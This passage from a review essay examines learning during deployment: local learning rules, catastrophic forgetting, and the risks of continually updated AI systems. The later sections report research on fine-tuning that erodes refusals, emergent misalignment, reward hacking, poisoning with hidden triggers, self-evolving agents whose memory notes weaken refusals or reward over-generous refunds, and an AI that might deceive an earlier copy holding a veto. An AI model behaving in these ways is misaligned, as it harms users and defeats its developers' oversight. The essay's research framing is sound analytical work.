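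The comparison with backpropagation is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. Backpropagation was the most accurate throughout training according to the caption of the accuracy graph, but the new method was more accurate according to the conclusion. The test was also easier than real use, since the objects were labelled and the network went through the frames repeatedly. Masoum Zadeh-Jousdani and colleagues acknowledge that they should ideally have tested it on separate videos made under different conditions.

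Reusing activity also helps least when the scene changes suddenly. If the target in the chain drops to 0, the middle activity should settle at 0.25. The old activity of 0.75 is twice as far from that as the forward-pass value of 0.5. Even at its best, the method used 50 steps per frame, while backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass. The look-ahead neurons of Senn and colleagues, which respond to how fast their voltage is changing, are a more ambitious solution, meant to remove the wait for activity to settle.

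### Systems that already update by backpropagation

Engineers have found ways to update networks in use without giving up backpropagation. In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights on a new input before answering. The input has no label, so the model trains on a task with a known answer, such as predicting how far the program has rotated a picture. A step of backpropagation improves the model at that task, and may also improve it at the main task because the two share layers. Some versions restore the old weights after each answer, while others keep the changes and so learn during deployment in the full sense.

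Recommendation systems have an easier signal to learn from. People's clicks show fairly quickly whether a suggestion appealed to them, so a company can keep retraining on recent clicks as tastes and products change.

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, does something similar with a large language model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to update all the weights, tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. By Cursor's own figures, from a comparison on live users, the updated model's code edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project,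 and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The company doesn't name the algorithm that calculates the changes, but it is almost certainly backpropagation, since nobody has trained a useful language model any other way. Noise and delays, rather than backpropagation, seem to keep the cycle from being shorter, and they would also affect a local rule. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy, so an update needs a large batch of them to make progress. A user's reaction can also take up to an hour to arrive, and the tests take time.

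Other companies can now buy this kind of service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, automatically retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's product. Its customers include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers.

Language models can also help produce their own updates. In SEAL, a method that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit its weights directly, with no training tools. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in eight sessions under the main protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five, and that the best edit raised its score on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

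This changes the weights without backpropagation or a local learning rule, but it is far from learning during deployment. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The model also had graded practice problems and could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting it. In a related experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a maths test about sixfold. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* quotes Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks Astra probably learned to do this from earlier experiments by people.

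### Do frontier models change while people use them?

As of late November 2026, there is no good public evidence that a leading AI developer offers a general-purpose model whose weights change during a conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data by not learning from use.

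Retraining between conversations is harder to rule out. AIgazine reported that xAI updated Grok 4.20 in a weekly cycle of collecting user feedback, training on it and testing the result before release. This secondary report is weaker evidence than Cursor's own account. If it is accurate, a frontier developer has at least tried frequent retraining, though each released version would still have had fixed weights for about a week.

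The most detailed proposal for going further comes from Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research, who on 27 October 2026 described a model that alternates between being awake and asleep. While awake, it takes in information and holds it in fast, short-term components. During sleep, it stops taking input, moves the information into newly activated long-term weights, and then trains on examples it has generated itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discusses what would follow "if this design ships", so the design was not yet part of a product. The sleep phase also shows that a system can learn from use without updating between inputs. It can store new information and do the compute-heavy part later, when backpropagation's need for a separate phase matters much less.

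Developers also have reasons unrelated to backpropagation for freezing weights. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of IBM's open AI models, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that static weights help people trust a system. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which he sees as a problem for security and consistency.

Personal weights would also take a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, a separate copy of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes per user. Storing only a small set of changes for each user would take less. Sharing one changing copy among all users would avoid per-user storage, but then one person's data could affect everyone's answers. A developer using a local rule would still have to choose between personal and shared weights.

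Some developers may not think the change is worth making. Dwarkesh Podcast describes their bet that long contexts will be enough. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model might be able to hold six months of experience in its context window instead of storing it in the weights. Others expect learning in the weights to become practical soon. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither this view nor the bet on long contexts depends on replacing backpropagation.

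### What a local rule would change

A local rule could help most in a small device that learns from a continuous signal. Suppose a robot's controller has 1,000 recurrent units and runs 100 steps per second. Backpropagation through an hour of activity would have to store 360 million numbers, or about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. E-prop's traces would take about 4 megabytes however long the robot ran, and the device would not have to stop and work backwards through the record.

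The saving matters even more on neuromorphic chips. Bellec and colleagues considered backpropagation through time infeasible on these chips but saw no serious obstacle to e-prop. Engineers have since tried e-prop on them, including in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* used a version of e-prop to learn robot arm movements from a single example.

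Rules that keep a running trace and update immediately have these advantages. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation have them only if their networks can settle as fast as the input changes, which is more plausible in a physical circuit than on a processor.

Developers who train large language models in data centres already provide the memory needed for the backward pass, and Cursor evidently can do so every few hours. The harder problems are getting a reliable signal from users, learning from data in the order it arrives without losing earlier abilities, and checking the result. A local rule solves none of these, and immediate updates could make checking harder. Cursor tests each new version before anyone uses it, but a system that changed after every input would be using its new weights before such a test could finish.

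## Can a network keep learning without losing what it knew?

A network that learns a new task can lose an old one even when a single set of weights could handle both. Suppose an output unit has one input that is on in both tasks, one that is on only in task A, and one that is on only in task B. The output should be 1 in task A and −1 in task B. Its weights start at zero, and it learns by the delta rule, which leaves the weights of inactive inputs unchanged.

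Training on task A raises the shared weight and A's private weight to 0.5 each, which gives the correct output of 1. When task B begins, the output is 0.5 and should be −1. The rule lowers the shared weight and B's private weight by 0.75 each, to −0.25 and −0.75. The unit's output is now correct for task B, but its output for task A has dropped from 1 to 0.25. A shared weight of 0 with private weights of 1 for A and −1 for B would have solved both tasks.

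This is catastrophic forgetting, and it happened under a local rule. While the unit trains on task B, no signal at the shared connection indicates that task A also depends on that connection, so locality alone cannot prevent forgetting.

### What the remedies cost

Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the unit above keeps alternating between the two tasks, its error on task A after each round falls to a quarter of its previous value, from 0.75 to 0.19 and then 0.05. But the system has to store old data and spend time retraining on it. In the extreme version, developers discard the old network and train a new one on all the data. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way to add substantial new data, which may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. In generative replay, a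 second network produces imitations of the old examples, so nobody has to store the originals, but that network also has to avoid forgetting.

Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight an importance and adds a penalty equal to that importance times the square of the weight's change. In the example, the shared weight and A's private weight are important after task A, while B's private weight is not. The unit can then solve task B without forgetting task A by moving B's private weight to −1.5 and leaving the others at 0.5.

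The penalty prevents a good solution when a new task requires a large change to an important weight. If task B had no private input, the shared weight would have to fall to −1. With a penalty as strong as the task's own loss, it settles at −0.25 instead, and the output is wrong by 0.75 in both tasks. A shared weight of −1 and a private weight of 2 for task A would solve both. EWC doesn't find this solution because it measures the importance of each weight separately, without recording that a rise in one can make up for a fall in another. Recording this for every pair of weights in a network with a million weights would require about half a trillion numbers.

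A network can also keep tasks apart by using different units for each. In a layer of 1,000 units, two inputs that each activate a random 500 will share about 250. If each activates only 20, they will share 0.4 on average, so learning about one input rarely changes the weights that the other uses. But what the network learns about one then rarely helps with the other. Progressive networks go further by freezing the old units and adding new ones for every task, so the network grows with each task.

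The brain may combine several of these remedies. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus and the neocortex are complementary learning systems. As *The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026) summarises their argument, a single system that learned quickly would suffer interference, so the brain pairs a fast system with a slow one. The hippocampus records an experience at once, perhaps partly by behavioural timescale plasticity, and later replays it so that the cortex can learn it gradually alongside older memories. Google Research's design with waking and sleeping phases follows a similar plan. The drawbacks are the need for a second memory and a delay before new knowledge reaches the slow system.

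### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed this by training networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks did not get harder, so lower accuracy on later tasks meant the networks were learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than one with no middle layers, and some did worse.

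In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to classify photographs while the number of classes rose from 5 to 100, five at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Dohare and colleagues kept training it on the old classes too, so forgetting cannot explain the result.

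Plasticity can also fail when the task never changes. A simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million time steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million time steps, it failed in every attempt. A learning robot changes its own behaviour and therefore the data it receives, even if the ground stays the same.

The team found that, along with the loss, the weights grew, the units' activities became more redundant, and many units died. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. It dies if this happens for every example, because the slope of its function is then always zero, so no error passes back through it and its incoming weights stop changing. In a test with 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, up to a quarter of the units died. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, about 60% died.

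Shrinking all the weights slightly at every step reduced the loss of plasticity, and adding small random changes helped further. The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful unit with a new one. It scores each unit by a running average of its activity times the total size of its outgoing weights. The new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb the output, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. In the 18-layer network, replacing about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. This result doesn't show that the method prevents forgetting, because the old classes were always in the training data.

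Dohare and colleagues tested only networks trained by backpropagation, but a predictive coding network with the same type of unit could fail in the same way. Once the network settles, a middle unit's error is proportional to the slope of its activation function. For a dead unit this slope is zero, so the error is zero and the incoming weights do not change. Asabuki and Fukai's model makes quiet neurons easier to excite, and this mechanism might revive a dead unit. But it is an addition to the learning rule and could be added to backpropagation too.

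### Do local rules interfere less?

Some researchers expect networks trained with local rules to forget less because each update is more selective. A companion preprint on Atmuri and Bhogarajula's system, *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026), proposes that networks may forget because backpropagation assigns credit by adjusting every weight according to a single overall loss. By contrast, *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) argues that local rules may struggle in large, deep networks because they don't account for how the loss depends on all the weights together.

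Atmuri and Bhogarajula trained their system, CMP, and a transformer of about the same size (6.5 million weights) on 15 kinds of text in sequence, including Wikipedia, Shakespeare, program code and Hindi. They measured forgetting as the average rise in bits needed to encode each byte of the earlier texts. The rise was 2.79 bits for the transformer without protection against forgetting, 2.25 for the transformer with a version of EWC, and 0.15 for CMP.

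This large difference probably has little to do with the learning rule. CMP makes its predictions with a single linear layer and updates that layer by the error times the input, which is the same step gradient descent would take. The layer's inputs come from an external memory and from sparse combinations of fixed random codes. CMP also slows learning in groups of weights that have already changed a lot. Any of these could reduce forgetting under backpropagation as well. CMP also predicted text much less accurately than the transformer, so it had less to forget. On handwritten digits presented two at a time, the sparse version of the system forgot at least as much as a dense one.

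The survey *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) includes a small demonstration with digits that compares a one-layer sparse coding network with an ordinary one-layer network. The demonstration is a reason to study sparse activity, but it does not isolate the effect of a local rule.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (Nalagatla and Grandhe, 2025) compared two ways of generating old examples for replay. One used a predictive coding network, and the other used a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, trained by backpropagation. Forgetting, measured as the drop from peak accuracy, was 2.1% with predictive coding and 5.8% with the autoencoder on images of digits. On photographs in 100 classes, it was 12.4% and 24.9%. But the two generators also differ in design, and one may have produced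 better imitations of the old examples. The paper also reports an average reduction in forgetting of 15.3%, although its table shows reductions of half or more.

### Letting activity settle first

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-controlled evidence for local rules. It compares predictive coding with backpropagation in networks that give the same outputs when their weights are the same. The paper calls the predictive coding approach prospective configuration because the activities settle into a pattern that fits the correct output before any weight changes.

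In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The network modeling this has one input for the river, one middle unit, and two outputs for the sound and the smell. All the weights start at 1, and the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the middle unit, which both outputs share, so the bear's expectation of smelling salmon also weakens.

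In predictive coding, the middle activity settles at 2/3. At that level the smell prediction is too low, so a new error appears at the smell output and the rule strengthens the connection to that output. This makes up for most of the change in the shared weight. The table shows the outputs after one update with a step size of 0.2. The last two rows show what would happen if the bear had no information about the smell that day.

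| Method | Sound (was 1, should be 0) | Smell (was 1, should stay 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Backpropagation, smell unknown | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding, smell unknown | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Predictive coding takes a smaller step than backpropagation, so the fair comparison is damage per unit of improvement. For every 0.1 improvement in the sound prediction, the smell prediction gets worse by 0.056 with backpropagation and by 0.017 with predictive coding. If the smell is unknown, the predictive coding figure rises to 0.069, slightly worse than backpropagation. Settling protects the old answer only when it is part of the current example, and in catastrophic forgetting it usually is not, because the old task's data are no longer available.

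Song and colleagues say that their principle reduces interference within a single association, and that the brain probably uses other mechanisms to reduce interference between several associations.

The paper tests forgetting between two tasks, made by splitting ten types of clothing into two groups of five. The network switched between the tasks every four updates, for 84 updates in total. Both tasks used the same five output units, and each hidden layer had 32 units. Predictive coding forgot less between turns and relearned faster, although the paper shows these results only as graphs. Since each task returned after four updates, the test is closer to frequent replay than to learning one task and never training on it again.

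Another test reassigned five of the ten output labels every 64 passes through the data, for 3,000 passes. The advantage over backpropagation was particularly large on this test. It measures how quickly a network adapts while keeping the knowledge that still applies, an ability that would be useful during deployment. But each update typically took about 60 settling steps. Song and colleagues compared the methods by number of updates, and backpropagation could have made many more updates with the same amount of computation.

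### Protecting old tasks through activity

A preservation signal can prevent some of the forgetting that settling alone does not. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a network learns a few classes at a time and must later choose among all of them. Every image of a new class trains the outputs for the old classes towards zero. The disturbance to the old classes varies from image to image, but EWC's penalty depends only on the weights, so it cannot cancel the disturbance for each image.

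The new method turns the penalty into a preservation signal, γ, to each neuron. This signal is strong when the current input uses connections that mattered for old tasks and have since changed. A learning signal, ψ, drives the network towards the correct output. Each neuron's activity settles at e^(ψ+γ) times the value its input would normally produce. The method searches for the weakest learning signal that still gives the correct output, which favours solutions that don't disrupt old tasks. The weights then change so that a weaker learning signal is enough next time.

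The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after the network had learned all the classes.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | 19.3 | 19.6 | 3.8 |
| Best of three weight-protection methods | 20.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| Control minimisation | 51.4 | 50.2 | 8.8 |
| Backpropagation with 200 stored examples | 71.1 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
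| Training on all classes together | 98.2 | 92.2 | 60.0 |

With ten classes that arrive two at a time, a score near 20% means that the network recognises little except the last two. Control minimisation scores much higher, but storing just 200 examples does better still. The networks were small. Those for digits had two layers of 100 units, and those for photographs had a single trainable layer of 100 or 1,000 units on top of a frozen network that others had already trained. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes too much computation for the method to work on much larger networks. The method also has to store an importance for every weight, and it has to be told when one task ends and the next begins.

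In an even smaller experiment, a network trained with a fully local rule forgot an old association after learning a new one. Li and Choa (2026), in *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics*, trained a network with 400 weights on two associations between ten sites. The rule combines a Hebbian term, a decay term and, where a target exists, the delta rule. After the network had learned association A and then B, the connections supporting A at the output had lost all the strength they had gained. The feedback connections for A barely changed, so a trace of the association remained, but the network no longer produced it. When Li and Choa alternated A and B instead of training them in sequence, the network kept both.

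### Fair comparisons and larger models

An experiment testing whether a local rule forgets less than backpropagation should give both the same network, equally careful tuning and the same access to old data.

| Study | Same network? | Backpropagation tuned separately? | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes, its learning rate | Neither side |
| Atmuri and Bhogarajula | No, only the same number of weights | No, same schedule for all | Neither side, but CMP has an external memory |
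| Nalagatla and Grandhe | No, different generators | Not reported | Both sides |
| de Haan and colleagues | Yes, apart from the added signals | Yes | One of the backpropagation methods only |
| Li and Choa | No comparison with backpropagation | – | – |

Only Song and colleagues isolate the effect of the learning rule, and they did not test whether its advantage holds when both methods can replay old examples. They also chose small networks because large ones exceeded 95% accuracy on the clothing images with either rule, so the advantage might shrink as networks grow. Most of these studies also used too few tasks to reveal a loss of plasticity, which Dohare and colleagues say may not occur over a small number of tasks.

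None of these experiments used a large language model. The largest text models tested, CMP and the transformer it was compared with, have about 1/60,000 as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of plasticity in large language models impossible because their experiments took 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network. Their results may not carry over directly to language models. Developers usually train those with variants of Adam, which worsened the loss of plasticity in the digit test, but they also shrink the weights during training, which reduced it.

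Cursor's five-hour cycle is evidence that a company can repeatedly update a large model and still have a useful product, but it isn't evidence that the company could skip testing each version for lost abilities. A model that changed with every conversation could lose abilities that nobody had thought to test, including safety behaviour its developer had trained.

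## What goes wrong when a deployed system keeps changing?

A language model learns to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can weaken this ability like any other it has learned. Developers usually add it late, by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Later training can weaken it even if the new examples contain nothing harmful.

### Safety training wears off

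In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on general instructions and answers with no harmful content, then measured the percentage of harmful requests the models answered. They changed all the weights in some runs and used LoRA in others, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
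|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights), all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

More safety training beforehand gave little protection. Versions trained on about 10,000 extra refusals answered no harmful requests at first, but after further training of all their weights on 100 harmless examples, they answered 60% of them (Llama) and 68% (Qwen).

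However, this training also damaged Llama's general ability. The models went through the examples five times, and Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples. After 5,000 it was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A careful developer would notice that drop and stop. The LoRA results are more worrying for a product, because Llama refused less and less while its test score fell by only about three points.

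Guo and colleagues also found that, after the extra training, a signal in favour of refusing still grew from layer to layer inside Llama, but a signal in favour of answering grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the weakened one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning models that take speech as input suppressed refusals but left the detection of harm intact.

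A single unit can reproduce this pattern. Suppose it answers a request if its output is positive and refuses if the output is negative. One input is on for every request and has a weight of 0.6. Another is on only for harmful requests and has a weight of −0.8. The output is 0.6 for a harmless request and −0.2 for a harmful one, so the unit refuses the harmful one. The unit then learns by the delta rule from harmless requests only, with a target of 1. The first weight rises to 1, which raises the output for a harmful request to 0.2, so the unit answers it even though the weight on the harm input has not changed.

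Repeated updates can add to the damage. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on medicine, then law, then programming. A safety score that combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias dropped from 91.4 to 43.6. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, raised the final score only to 52.1, and mixing safety examples into each dataset raised it to 64.8. Their method kept it at 85.2 by removing the part of each update that would disturb weights important for safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise treats lost safety as a case of forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even training on school mathematics can weaken refusals, though harmful data weaken them more.

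### Narrow training can change broad behaviour

Losing refusals makes a model more obedient to people with bad intentions. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow task starts to give hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions on other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this in February 2025 and gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 when fine-tuned the same way.

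The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the figure was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls that help explain the effect. Training on the same code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in each example asked for insecure code, say for a security lesson. Fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests didn't cause it either. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. A model may already have features that represent a malicious character, and strengthening them is one way to get better at writing code that harms its user.

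The persona experiment supports this explanation. The researchers found a set of directions that already existed in the activity of a 14-billion-weight model before any fine-tuning. When they removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added them to a model that had not been fine-tuned, it gave misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

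The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They divided each increase in bad behaviour by the largest increase possible, so a model that went from behaving badly in 20% of answers to 40% would score 0.25. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size, whereas Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in stronger models. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8's score may be near zero because 48 of its 64 layers combine information from different words by a mechanism other than attention, and LoRA left that mechanism unchanged.

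Domingues and colleagues also trained matched versions on the same prompts with good answers, using one pass through the data and a low learning rate. These versions hardly changed, so harmless training doesn't always make a system less safe. Training intensity seems to matter a great deal.

A coding assistant that learned from its users would see plenty of insecure code, but it would be mixed with better code. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. A faulty reward is a more likely cause, because a product that learns from users' reactions could accidentally reward tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on such tricks, which are known as reward hacking.

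### Agents that change their own memory and tools

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or browsing the web. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that improve themselves, and distinguishes changes to the weights from changes to memory, tools and workflow. Only changes to the weights are learning during deployment in the narrow sense.

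One test of changing weights used models that set themselves programming problems and learned from solving them. Their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Some of these models started from base versions without the usual safety training, so their decline is weaker evidence that such training wears off. After a separate agent trained itself to use a computer, it began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

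Memory alone had equally large effects. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight model wrote notes on strategies drawn from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

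In a simulated customer-service job, an agent was stable for 50 rounds, but its behaviour changed abruptly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had come to associate refunds with good ratings and was offering them too freely. This was one run with ten test questions, so it shows how such a change can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

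Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested memory more thoroughly by keeping the weights of seven models fixed and letting agents collect notes only from harmless tasks. Unsafe behaviour increased in every model on all three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51% when it gathered notes as it worked. The rate was only 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes, so the increase came from the notes' content rather than the longer input. The notes described how to finish tasks but never when to decline them. Retrieving more notes made behaviour less safe, and safety had still not recovered after 800 steps. Adding notes about past refusals helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

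Tools and workflows can go wrong in ways that inspecting the weights would not reveal. One of Shao and colleagues' agents wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where ages and postcodes could still identify patients. Another system searched for a better sequence of steps for programming tasks and selected one that made three attempts and chose among them. This cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the choosing step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

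Changes outside the weights are easier to vet and reverse than changes to the weights. *DoppelVet* (2026) let agents revise their own programs for ten generations. With monitoring and rollback switched off, 47.4% of starting points led to at least one harmful revision. The paper's vetting method reduced this to 0.9% while keeping about 90% of the opportunities for safe updates. But the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that blocking a bad action usually does not remove the memory or workflow that led to it.

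### When outsiders supply the lessons

People can also make a changing system worse on purpose. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to pick up ways of speaking from the people who talked to it. Users fed it racist and abusive material, Tay posted similar messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, and it is unclear how much the underlying system had learned.

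The modern worry is poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to teach a system something its developer did not intend. Filtering out harmful content may not prevent this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. The researchers controlled all the training data, so the experiment doesn't establish that an outsider could do the same through a few conversations.

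Poisoning can also be hard to notice afterwards. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, so ordinary questions would not have exposed the misalignment.

Outsiders can also compromise agents through tools that the agents collect from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to adopt them. The most careful model refused 7.3% of the time, and 69% of the time when explicitly told to check for danger.

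Such an attack can affect every user if they share the same weights, but it mostly harms the attacker's own copy if each user has personal weights. Updating in large batches dilutes each contribution and leaves time to look for odd patterns, while updating after every input does neither.

### Byrnes on systems that cannot stop learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that developers won't be able to avoid these problems by freezing the weights of a brain-like artificial general intelligence, which would learn by principles similar to the brain's and could do anything people can. Brains have no separate training phase. When a person works out how two seemingly conflicting facts can both be true, the same learning process operates at any age, and later thinking builds on the result. Byrnes compares a person without this ability to someone with amnesia. He therefore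 considers continual learning, or something equivalent, essential for such a system.

He also considers it bad for safety. A system might sincerely try to behave well today, then spend six months reading, having new ideas and forming new concepts. Passing a test today is weak evidence of what it will want by then. Reading its internal state doesn't solve the problem either. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of revisions to his series, he asks whether developers would have to keep pausing the system to analyse it again, and whether a less careful competitor would then overtake them. He thinks letting an earlier copy veto the later system's decisions might help, but the later system might learn to deceive the earlier one.

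Byrnes nevertheless thinks the main danger lies outside the part that learns to predict. He divides the brain into two subsystems, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution and supplies rewards for things such as food, warmth and company. Byrnes argues that prediction can teach the cortex what is true but not what ought to be. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never come to pursue a goal such as justice. A brain-like system would get its motives from whatever reward function its programmers wrote, and a badly chosen function could leave it indifferent to human welfare.

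However, goals can change even when the reward function is fixed. The steering subsystem has no built-in concept of a colleague, yet people feel shame in front of colleagues. Byrnes proposes learned circuits called Thought Assessors, which predict how the steering subsystem will respond to whatever the cortex is representing. Those predictions influence the rewards. If the cortex's concepts change, the situations that feel rewarding or shameful can change too.

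Asterisk's essay presents the theory sympathetically but calls it "far from validated in its details". The division also fits language models poorly. A language model acts by predicting the next word, so changing its predictions directly changes its behaviour. Harmless text can therefore erode refusals with no reward function involved. Even a system that only predicts can affect the world if people act on its forecasts, and that problem needs separate treatment.

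### The case for letting systems change

Freezing a model's weights preserves its mistakes as well as its good behaviour. A model that gives wrong advice about a medicine will tend to keep giving it until the developer releases a new version or works around the error. Norms also change: a term that was neutral when the training data were collected can become an insult, and a new law can make ordinary advice illegal. Byrnes similarly concedes that a later system might have changed for the better, in which case an earlier copy with a veto would hold it back.

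There is good evidence that further training can repair damage. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful answers back to 0%, and after training on 5,000 they needed 50. The unit described earlier behaves the same way. If it learns from one harmful request with a target of −1 until the error is gone, both weights fall by 0.6. Its output is then −1 for harmful requests but still positive, at 0.4, for harmless ones. Betley and colleagues report that a modest amount of training on good examples substantially reduces emergent misalignment, even if those examples come from another narrow subject.

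Repair isn't always so complete. After Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models extra safety training, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training. In all these cases, researchers knew what had gone wrong and chose examples to fix it. A developer can do the same by preparing a new version of a frozen model. The evidence is therefore stronger for frequent, supervised updates than for a system that changes by itself.

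### What should carry over to local rules?

Most of this evidence comes from language models trained by backpropagation, and none of the experiments used a local predictive rule. Whether a finding also applies to systems that use such a rule depends on what caused it.

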